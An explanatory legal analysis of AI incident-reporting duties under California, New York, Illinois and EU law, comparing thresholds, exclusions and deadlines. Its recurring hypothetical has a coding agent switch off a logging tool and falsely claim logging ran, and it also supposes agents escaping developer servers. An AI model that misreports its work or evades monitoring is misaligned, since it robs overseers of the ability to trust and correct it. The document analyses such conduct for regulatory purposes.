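# Exemptions and Documentation Duties in Mandatory AI Incident Reporting Rules

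## What the reporting rules require and what the developer decides

Mandatory AI incident reporting is a legal duty on AI developers to notify a public authority of certain harmful or dangerous events. California has imposed such a duty since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. The European Union has one duty for the most capable general-purpose models and another, which does not yet apply, for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. All of these duties cover only serious events, and the developer is the first to decide whether an event is serious enough to report, usually without any official knowing that there is a decision to make.

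### Incidents, near misses and the threshold

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied accident reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides. Their working definition covers harm events, which did real damage, and near misses, which could have done damage but did not because of luck or a safeguard. Both differ from a hazard, which is a flaw in the system before anything has happened. If a chatbot will give a recipe for a nerve agent to anyone who phrases the request cleverly, that weakness is a hazard. If someone obtains the recipe and the police arrest him before he mixes anything, the event is a near miss. If he poisons people, it is a harm event.

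Reports of near misses help prevent accidents because they can expose the same weaknesses before anyone dies. American aviation does much to collect such reports. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes through which the Federal Aviation Administration collects incident reports from pilots, dispatchers, technicians and others. The AI laws are much narrower. Each requires a report only when an event meets certain conditions, known as the reporting threshold.

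One reason is that a model with millions of users makes mistakes all day, and an office that received reports of all of them would struggle to find the few that matter. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law, lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

The other reason is the penalty. Wei and Heim separate two purposes of incident reporting, learning from accidents and holding companies to account, and find that few systems serve both, because people report less freely to an agency that can fine them. The state AI laws impose fines for failing to report, so they need a threshold that a developer can know it has crossed. Most near misses fall below that threshold. This fits awkwardly with the purpose stated in the opening findings of the California Legislature's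 *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which is to let government monitor, assess and respond if dangerous capabilities emerge. That purpose is mostly about learning, and government can learn as much from a near miss as from a disaster.

### The regimes now on the books

The three state laws share a template and most of their vocabulary. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, such a model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

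SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its penalty clause covers only the large ones. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, has the same gap. A small company with one very large training run would therefore have to report to the state, but would face no fine under either act for failing to do so. New York's act also exempts accredited universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI.

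Illinois came third. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026; Capitol News Illinois (2026) dates the signing event to the 6th. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor don't begin until 2028. The reporting section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no later date, so incident reporting should begin when the act takes effect.

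The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) imposes two separate reporting duties. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, falls in this class. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, which are AI products that either serve listed uses, such as recruitment, or act as safety components of regulated goods. These providers may never have trained a large model. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

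| Regime | In force | Who must report | Receiving body | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation; large frontier developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | All frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | DIGIT, an office of the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risk, as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; large frontier developers only |
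| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | All frontier developers | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risk, as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
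| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Providers of high-risk systems | Market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred | At most 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Set by member states; the Act's ceiling for most provider breaches is €15 million or 3% of turnover |

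The Californian entries were still current in late 2026. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms the start date, and Infobae (2026), writing after New York opened its online portal on 10 November, gave California's deadline as 15 days. Infobae also reports, citing the New York regulator, that the 24-hour warning to the police or another safety agency does not replace the 72-hour report to the state, so a developer facing an imminent danger has to send both.

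No federal law in the United States imposes a comparable duty on frontier developers. As of 2 December 2026, states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The closest proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which two House members introduced on 23 July. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations in incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 19 November, one sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a new version that would let more protective state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that her version would also expand incident reporting and that her Republican co-sponsor has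 not agreed to the changes. The state requirements in the table could be stronger or weaker in a year.

### The decision in five steps

In a hypothetical case, a developer runs a coding agent on its own servers before releasing the model, which is an example of internal use. The agent switches off a logging tool, finishes its task, and writes in its summary that logging ran throughout, but nobody is harmed.

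1. Notice the event. An engineer or a piece of monitoring software has to spot the gap in the logs. A user or a journalist might expose a failure in a public product, but an event inside the company may have no outside witness. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify critical safety incidents, the state laws' name for events that must go to the authority. The method is theirs to choose.

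2. Establish the facts. Staff reconstruct what the agent did, whether anyone had told it to, whether the session was a test, and which other systems it could reach. The reporting period may start before they finish. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the text of the duty as it will stand in January, 72 hours run from a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from the moment the developer learns enough to believe so reasonably. Illinois uses only the reasonable belief. California counts from "discovering" the incident and does not define the word. All three states let a developer amend a report later, which weakens the excuse that the investigation was still open.

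3. Apply the legal test. The state definition has four branches, and three of them require actual harm. The logging case can only fall under the fourth, which concerns a model that deceives its developer, and then only if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk (roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident). That depends in part on what this model could do if it slipped its controls. To answer, the developer will probably turn to its capability evaluations, which are tests of whether a model can do a given task, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Often it designed and ran those tests itself.

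4. Record the reasoning. SB 53 and New York's reporting section do not oblige a developer to write down why it decided against reporting. Article 55 of the EU Act does require providers to document serious incidents, but an event that the provider has judged not to be serious is the very one at issue. A practical guide in the National Law Review (2026) advises companies to note when they learned the relevant facts, who assessed the event and when they took the decision, and to document the conclusion.

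5. Report or close. A report under any of the state laws gives the date, a short description and the reasons why the incident qualifies. If the developer closes the file instead, it sends nothing about that decision. The states have a form for explaining why an event qualifies and none for explaining why it does not.

Every step before the last takes place inside the company, and if the company closes the file without reporting, the last one does too. Cal OES, DIGIT and the Illinois agency review the reports that developers submit, but none of them would routinely review an incident that a developer judged to be below the threshold. The authorities could also learn of incidents in other ways. Members of the public may report them in all three states, California protects certain employees who raise concerns, and large frontier developers must periodically send the authorities summaries of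 their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But in the logging case, someone not involved in the decision would first have to know about the incident.

Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as trusting companies to manage risk and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify what the companies claim. That description fits incident reports well enough, since the authority has a document to examine. It fits a decision not to report much less well, because the company has given the authority no claim to verify.

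The developer also has a stake in the decision. Reporting an incident exposes a model that the company may be about to sell to scrutiny, while staying silent has no consequences unless the event comes to light and the Attorney General persuades a court that it met the definition. But the state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, which makes it less risky to report a doubtful case, and a company that expects a leak has good reason to report early. It is hard to know how these incentives balance in practice, partly because the evidence would have to come from incidents that nobody reported.

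### Three kinds of exemption

The word "exemption" covers three different situations, and they leave very different traces.

Most often the event falls outside the definition of a reportable incident. An inaccurate answer, a malfunction or a complaint does not automatically qualify, according to the National Law Review guide. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) would not by itself meet the states' provision on stolen weights, which requires death or bodily injury. In such cases the developer concludes that the duty to report never arose, without invoking an exemption or asking anyone's permission. Many of these conclusions are obvious, but some depend on a judgment of degree, such as whether a risk increased "materially", and honest people could disagree.

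An express exclusion exempts an event that might otherwise be reportable. The important one for frontier developers is the evaluation exclusion, which covers deceptive behaviour that appeared in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The definition of catastrophic risk contains others. For example, it excludes risk from information that is already public in much the same form and risk from lawful activity of the federal government. To use an exclusion, the developer has to rely on a particular fact, such as the purpose of a test, which makes the conclusion easier to check afterwards, provided that someone recorded the purpose before the test began.

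Equivalence applies to a developer, not to individual events. Cal OES and DIGIT may each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal standard, the state treats it as compliant for as long as it does. Breaking the federal standard violates the state act, so the developer has only exchanged one set of reporting rules for another. The authority also knows in advance which developers are using this option, whereas it does not know when a developer has privately decided that an event was too minor to report or was part of a test.

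New York requires a developer on the federal route to send DIGIT a copy of each incident report when it sends the report to the federal authorities. California has no such clause, and the federal standard need not provide for reports to the state, so Cal OES could receive no reports of those incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that in Illinois the federal standard must also require third-party audits at least as rigorous as the state's own. The federal route is of little use at present because no federal duty is in force. However, a federal agency could open it in California and New York without waiting for Congress, because a guidance document would be enough in those states.

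## Applying the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois took their definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word from California. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois act as modelled "in significant part" on the other two states' acts, and this definition follows theirs even more closely than that phrase suggests. A developer that has worked out whether an event is reportable in California has therefore mostly answered the same question for New York and Illinois. The main difference is how long it then has to report.

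### The four branches

The weights branch covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, unauthorised changes to them, and their exfiltration (copying them out of the company), but only if the intrusion results in death or bodily injury. One victim is enough, and the injury need not be serious. Copying a file injures nobody, so a theft is almost never reportable when it happens. If thieves copy the weights in February, and in June a gang uses the copy to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies as a result, the February theft becomes a critical safety incident. By then a warning would be far too late to help, and the developer may never learn that the gang used its model. A decision not to report a theft of weights is therefore provisional, since the theft becomes reportable if someone later uses the weights to cause death or injury.

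The mass-harm branch covers harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Most events fail here on scale. The harm has to come from a single incident to which the model materially contributed, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have been doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
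- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The thresholds leave out some events that most people would expect a safety law to cover. If a terrorist makes a nerve agent with expert help from a frontier model and kills 12 people, then on the natural reading the developer has no duty to report the attack in any of the three states. Nobody has stolen any weights, the model has stayed under control and has not deceived its developer, and fewer than 50 people have died. One could argue that a catastrophic risk "materialises" as soon as such an attack succeeds, however many people it kills. SB 53 lends that argument some support because it says the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". The reading is still strained, since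 a catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The cyberattack item applies only when a model acts without human oversight, and the definition does not require that oversight to be well-intentioned. A criminal group that uses a model to break into banks, choosing the targets and approving each step, is providing human oversight, so its attack could do $2 billion of damage without meeting the item.

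The loss-of-control branch covers loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury". None of the acts defines loss of control, but in practice the injury requirement will decide most cases without a definition. Property damage does not count under this branch. If an agent escapes its developer's servers and wipes $900 million of other companies' data, the incident falls outside this branch because nobody was injured, and outside the mass-harm branch because the damage is below the $1 billion threshold.

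The last branch, deception, is the only one that requires no harm. It applies when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that lies to a customer doesn't qualify. The phrase "to subvert" also implies a purpose, or at least something that works like one. In the logging case from the previous section, an agent switched off a logging tool and then wrote that logging had run throughout. Investigators would have to ask whether the agent disabled the tool to escape monitoring, or because it slowed the task down, and then filled in its summary with a stock phrase.

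Two further conditions remove most of the remaining cases. The first is the evaluation exclusion, under which the deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without it, the developer that tested hardest for deception would have to file the most reports. But "this behavior" means deceptive subversion of controls, so an evaluation of something else should not qualify. If a model unexpectedly falsifies the logs during a test of its hacking skill, the developer cannot use the exclusion on the literal wording, because the test was not designed to elicit the falsification. Excluding everything that happens during testing would make the words "designed to elicit this behavior" redundant. The distinction matters in practice because the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in a cyber evaluation.

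The exclusion is less clear when a model in a genuine deception test starts deceiving people or systems that were never part of the test. "Context" could cover only the test environment or everything that results from the test. A developer that relies on the wider meaning takes a risk, particularly in California, where the law has a liberal-construction clause.

The deception must also occur in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which is the hardest phrase in the definition. The acts provide no baseline for the increase. A developer could compare the risk with its own last assessment of the model, with the same model behaving honestly, or with rival models already on sale, and get different answers. The acts also leave open whether the deception has to raise the risk or only reveal it. If engineers catch the agent and shut it down within the hour, the episode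 has probably made nobody less safe, but they have learned that the model will conceal its actions, and a later disaster may look much more likely. The verb "demonstrates" fits revealing a risk better than raising one, so a developer that decides not to report because it contained the incident in time is relying on the weaker reading.

On either reading, the increase must be in the risk of a catastrophe as the acts define it. A model that cannot write working malware, advise on weapons or operate for long without help could make false statements about its logs every day without coming near the threshold, though the same statements from a much more capable model might cross it.

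### Exclusions inside "catastrophic risk"

The definition of catastrophic risk has three exclusions of its own. Only the mass-harm and deception branches use that term, so a developer cannot invoke these exclusions when stolen weights or a loss of control have led to an injury.

The most contestable exemption concerns public information. It excludes risk from information that a model outputs if people can already get that information, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. A rival chatbot's answer therefore doesn't count as a public source. It is less clear what "form" means when every fact in a dangerous answer appears in some journal article but nobody has put the facts together. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September that year, contrasts a search engine, which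 might point someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model, which can synthesise that information and guide the user through making one. If synthesis is the danger, a developer claiming the exemption should have to find a public source that already puts the facts together. This is an inference from a committee paper, though, and would not bind a court.

Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government but does not mention state or foreign governments. It is unclear whether this exclusion extends to a private contractor working for a federal agency. A separate clause in SB 53 may matter more to developers with defence work. It says the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body, so a contract that forbids the developer from disclosing an incident might override the duty to report it.

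The remaining exclusion exempts harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". This seems to add little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution. It might reassure a developer whose model writes customer letters inside a bank's payment system if that system fails for reasons unrelated to the model.

All three acts also exclude a fall in the value of equity from property damage. If a company spends $300 million repairing the damage from an autonomous cyberattack and its shares lose $5 billion in value, only the $300 million counts towards the threshold.

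### What the 2025 amendments removed

SB 53 was once considerably broader. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, announced amendments in a press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. He based them on the advice of a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened after vetoing an earlier AI bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July and predating the committee's other paper of the same title, sets out the definitions as they then stood.

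| Element | Bill as amended on 8 July 2025 | Act as signed on 29 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Scale of catastrophic risk | More than 100 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, scheme or course of conduct | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion, from a single incident |
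| Cyberattacks within catastrophic risk | The model can conduct one or assist in one | The model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | Any deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | The same, but only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
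| Models | All of a large developer's foundation models | Frontier models only |

Under the July text, a developer would have had to report a theft of weights within 15 days of discovering it, even if nobody ever used them. The logging case would probably have been reportable too, once investigators had shown that the agent was trying to escape monitoring. Both are near misses that others could learn from, but within about two months the text no longer covered either. Not all the changes favoured developers, since the casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50, but the lower threshold helps only after a disaster has happened.

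The public record gives little justification for these choices. The committee's September analysis lists the restriction of some categories to events "that actually result in harm" among about a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns", without justifying it separately. The same list includes dropping a plan for independent audits and adding exclusions for public information and federal activity. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry, which fits the committee's account. The record does contain an argument of principle for the public-information exclusion, since the working group had advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines.

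The best argument for the harm requirement is that rules backed by fines need to be clear, and a death is easier to identify than a dangerous situation. That would explain the changes to the weights and loss-of-control branches, but not the change to the deception branch, where the amendment replaced a mostly factual test with a judgment of degree that experts could dispute for months. All the amendments reduce the number of reports. This conflicts with the working group's reasoning, which the September analysis quotes. The group wanted both mandatory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users, to gather as much evidence as possible.

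Some of the wider wording remains in the whistleblower chapter of California's Labor Code. There, the part of the definition on model weights includes damage to property and covers all foundation models. This wording only affects which employees are protected, because the chapter covers those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not create a duty to report.

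### Where New York and Illinois depart from California

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, and the Illinois act keep California's four branches, definition of catastrophic risk and exclusions without substantive change. The three states' laws differ in the surrounding provisions.

| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
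| Event that starts the ordinary clock | Discovering the incident | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Link to the 24-hour rule | Ordinary duty is "subject to" it | Ordinary duty is "subject to" it | No such words |
| Frontier developer | Has trained a frontier model or begun to, and has used or intends to use the necessary computing power | Same as California | Trains or begins to train one; no mention of intention |
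| Supplying a model for research | Counts as deployment unless the main purpose is developing or evaluating the model | Same as California | Does not count if the main purpose is researching the model |
| Incidents involving smaller models | Law encourages voluntary reports | No such clause | Law encourages voluntary reports |
| Responsibility of others | No express clause | Large developers may assert that another person or factor caused the harm | No express clause |
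| Bodies outside the act | None named | Universities in the state doing AI research; Empire AI, a research computing consortium | None named |
| Contents of a report | Set through the state's reporting form | Same as California | Date, reasons and description written into the duty itself |
| Official review of the definitions | Department of Technology advises each year on the definitions of frontier model and developer only | DIGIT may recommend any change to the act, from 2028 | State agency may recommend any change to the act, by 2029 |

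Most of these differences will rarely change the outcome. Illinois's law does not refer to intention, which could matter to a company early in its first very large training run, when it plans to use 10^26 operations but has not yet done so. New York's clause on the responsibility of others makes it explicit that a developer can argue the death had some other cause, though a developer could presumably argue this anywhere.

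The last row may be more important than it looks. California's Department of Technology must review each year whether the law covers the right models and companies, but its mandate doesn't include reviewing whether the law covers the right incidents. If the harm requirement proves too narrow, the annual reports in New York and Illinois are an official way to recommend changing it.

### When each clock starts

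California's deadline looks the most generous but is the hardest to calculate. The codified section, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, gives a developer 15 days to report after "discovering the critical safety incident". A developer might discover the event on one day, learn a week later the facts that make it a critical safety incident, and formally conclude that it was one a month after that.

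The right to amend a report later suggests that the clock starts early, because it implies that lawmakers expected first reports to rest on incomplete facts. The bill's opponents seem to have understood it the same way. In a letter that the committee reprints, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that "all facts may not be known within 15 days of discovery". That objection would be much weaker if discovery came only at the end of an investigation. The groups also asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, which the final act does not provide.

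New York's 72 hours run from a determination "or" from facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", and the text doesn't specify which governs when the two fall on different days. A developer could argue that meeting either deadline is enough, so it can wait for its own determination. That would make the reasonable-belief test almost useless, because a company will nearly always have grounds for a reasonable belief before it makes a formal determination. It is safer to count from whichever comes first. Illinois avoids the problem by using reasonable belief alone.

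Reasonable belief is an objective test, so the reporting period starts when the developer has the facts, even if nobody there has drawn the obvious conclusion. But none of the acts explains whose knowledge counts as the developer's, so it is unclear whether an engineer's private suspicion, a ticket in a bug tracker or a briefing for the legal department would be enough.

Adding dates to the logging case shows how much this matters. The dates are in 2027, when all three laws will be in force.

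- On Monday 1 March at 9 a.m., an engineer notices the gap in the logs and the false sentence in the agent's summary.
- On Tuesday 9 March at 9 a.m., investigators finish establishing that the session was ordinary work and that the agent disabled the tool to avoid monitoring. The evaluation team also sends results showing that the model can break into well-defended networks without help. Assume that these facts together support a reasonable belief that the episode was a critical safety incident.
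- On Tuesday 30 March at 9 a.m., the company's safety committee meets and determines that it was.

| State | Starting point | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| California | 1 March, if discovery means noticing the event | 16 March |
| California | 9 March, if it means learning the facts that make it an incident | 24 March |
| California | 30 March, if it means reaching a formal conclusion | 14 April |
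| New York | 9 March, reasonable belief | 12 March, 9 a.m. |
| New York | 30 March, if the developer may wait for its own determination | 2 April, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois | 9 March, reasonable belief | 12 March, 9 a.m. |

The committee took three weeks to meet. In Illinois that delay does not help the company, because the report is already 18 days late when the committee meets. In New York and California the delay helps only if a court accepts the reading most favourable to the developer.

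A slow investigation can postpone the deadlines. Suppose the evaluation team is busy and sends its results on 23 March instead of 9 March. No one has the facts that support a reasonable belief until then, so the deadline in both New York and Illinois moves to 9 a.m. on 26 March. California's moves to 7 April if discovery means learning the relevant facts, but it doesn't move if the clock started when the engineer noticed the gap. The reasonable-belief test therefore prevents a company from gaining time by holding back a conclusion, but it can give more time to a company that investigates slowly. The acts' reporting sections set no deadline for investigating a suspicious event, though the company's own published safety framework may contain one.

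In all three states, a developer must warn the police or another appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering that an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In the example, if investigators discovered at 9 a.m. on 9 March that the agent was still running and had reached a hospital's systems, the warning would be due by 9 a.m. on 10 March. In California, a large developer would still have to file its 15-day report after alerting law enforcement, according to the committee's September analysis, although the ordinary duty is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which could be read to mean that the warning replaces the report.

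The 24-hour rule has a serious gap because it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. The committee's staff seem to have overlooked this. Their example of an event that would require an immediate call to law enforcement is a developer detecting that its model "helped develop a bioweapon". But a weapon that has not been released has harmed nobody, so however imminent the danger, there is no critical safety incident and no 24-hour duty unless the model also deceived its developer in the required way. The same gap applies to stolen weights. When the committee first proposed the rule in July, theft alone was an incident, so the developer would have had to give the warning if a theft put lives at immediate risk. The later amendment required an injury, which defeated much of the rule's purpose. A sensible company would call the police anyway, but the reporting acts would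 not require it to.

### Following a federal rule instead

The equivalence clauses described in the previous section let a developer follow a designated federal standard instead of state requirements. The effect on an individual incident depends on how much of the state law the federal standard replaces, and the three states differ on this more than their similar wording suggests.

New York's clause covers only the duty to report incidents, including the 24-hour rule, while California's covers the whole section on incident reporting. Neither clause covers the periodic summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a large developer would still have to send those in both states. In Illinois, a developer that follows the designated federal standard complies with the entire act, including the parts on safety frameworks and transparency, which probably explains why Illinois sets more conditions.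 The federal standard must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois act, and the audits it requires must cover both risk assessments and incident reporting.

Voluntary federal guidance can become compulsory for a company that declares it will follow it, because a guidance document can serve as the federal standard. The state treats the developer as compliant "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard, so a developer that meets only part of the standard is only partly protected.

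What a developer must report then depends on how closely the federal definition of an incident matches the state's. "Substantially equivalent" allows some variation. A federal standard could be stricter than state law by covering stolen weights without requiring an injury, and it could also use a different test for deception. A developer on the federal route would have to apply that test, and whether an episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk" might no longer determine whether the developer had to report it.

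None of the acts names a federal standard. California and New York leave the designation to their agencies' discretion, and both require it to end if the standard stops meeting the conditions. The Illinois agency "shall" designate at least one standard on its website, though it may currently have no suitable one to choose. Before relying on this route, a developer needs to find a designation in the state's regulations or, for Illinois, on the agency's website, and file its declaration with that state. Until then, the state's own definition and deadline apply.

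## Applying the thresholds in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU counts many events as reportable that the American states do not. Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if any of these results follows from it, "directly or indirectly":

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
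- an infringement of obligations under EU law meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough for a serious incident under the EU definition. The nerve-agent attack described in the previous section, which killed 12 people, would therefore qualify if the model's help led to it, although it would not be reportable in any of the three states. However, the EU definition has no equivalent of the states' deception branch. The logging case, where an agent switched off a monitoring tool and lied about it, is not a serious incident because nobody was harmed, however dangerous the model is.

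The duties in Articles 55(1)(c) and 73 both rely on this definition. Article 55(1)(c) obliges providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report", without undue delay, relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). That wording does not require the harm to have happened in the EU. Article 73 applies to a frontier developer only if it also sells a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool.

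Unlike Article 55, Article 73 does not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties less than a week before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. Some reference pages, such as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, have shown the original date.

### A definition for systems and a duty for models

A model is the trained network, and a system is the model plus whatever lets it act, such as a chat window or access to a server. Article 3(49) covers incidents of systems, while Article 55 binds providers of models. Read literally, the Act requires these providers to report something it does not define for them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) acknowledges the mismatch and refers model providers to the Code of Practice and to the Commission's separate guidelines on general-purpose models.

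The mismatch rarely matters when a model is running. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent that attacks a network fits that definition, even if its developer built it only for an internal test. The theft of a model's weights is harder to classify. The European Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, and copying the file causes neither a deviation nor a malfunction. On the Act's wording alone, the theft leads to a serious incident only when someone runs the copy and causes one of the listed harms.

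Unreleased models are the bigger problem, because Article 55 does not seem to apply to an accident with a model that nobody outside the company can use. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in Article 3(63), leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) excludes testing before release from the whole Act, unless it takes place in real-world conditions. And a company becomes a model's provider only by placing it on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity.

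The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), however, suggest that models still in training are not wholly outside the Act. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, the first stage of training, which gives the model its general abilities. Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risk throughout that lifecycle. They must also notify the Commission once they know that a model will exceed 10^25 operations, which may be before training has finished.

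The two positions are compatible if the duties cover the whole life of any model that eventually reaches the market. Under this reading, a developer that has an accident in testing may not know whether the duties apply, because it may not yet have decided whether to release the model. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

The guidelines also treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, whether the work happens before or after release. So if a company has released a model and an experimental version of it breaks out of a test, the incident involves a model already on the market. If the experimental model comes from a new pre-training run, it is a different model, and the research exclusion may apply even if the damage is identical.

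A company that uses an unreleased model to write its commercial software is not obviously doing research or prototyping. But under recital 97 of the Act, the duties for models should also not apply to purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. If the model writes most of a product's code, the developer would struggle to argue that this work is not essential to the product. It would have a much better case for a model that sorts internal memos, unless that model affected someone outside the company.

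### What signatories of the Code have promised

The Code of Practice, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in full, turns Article 55's short sentence into a procedure. Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle" and has four measures.

Measure 9.1 requires signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easy for users, downstream companies and others to report incidents to them or to the authorities. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that they must also consider the Code's methods for monitoring released models, which include watching software repositories, known malware and public forums. These requirements are more specific than the state laws, which let developers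 choose their own method. But nearly all of these sources would reveal harm in the outside world and would do little to expose an agent misbehaving on the company's own test servers.

Measure 9.2 sets the contents of a report. The first report must give, to the best of the signatory's knowledge:

- the start and end dates of the incident;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
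- the material available on the model's involvement;
- the company's response;
- any action that it recommends to the authorities.

Later reports add a root cause analysis, which covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. They also include any patterns from monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. A signatory that does not yet have some of this information must record the gap in its report, so it cannot delay the report because its investigation is unfinished.

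Measure 9.3 sets the deadlines, which depend on what the model's involvement led to.

| Result | First report due | Covered by Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days | Not as such |
| Death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

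Each deadline runs from the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. If a developer reads about a fatal accident on Monday and learns on Friday that its model contributed, the deadline runs from Friday. The deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", a phrase the Code does not define.

Until the incident is resolved, the signatory must send an updated report at least every four weeks. It must send the final report within 60 days of the resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Measure 9.4 sets how long signatories must keep the documents.

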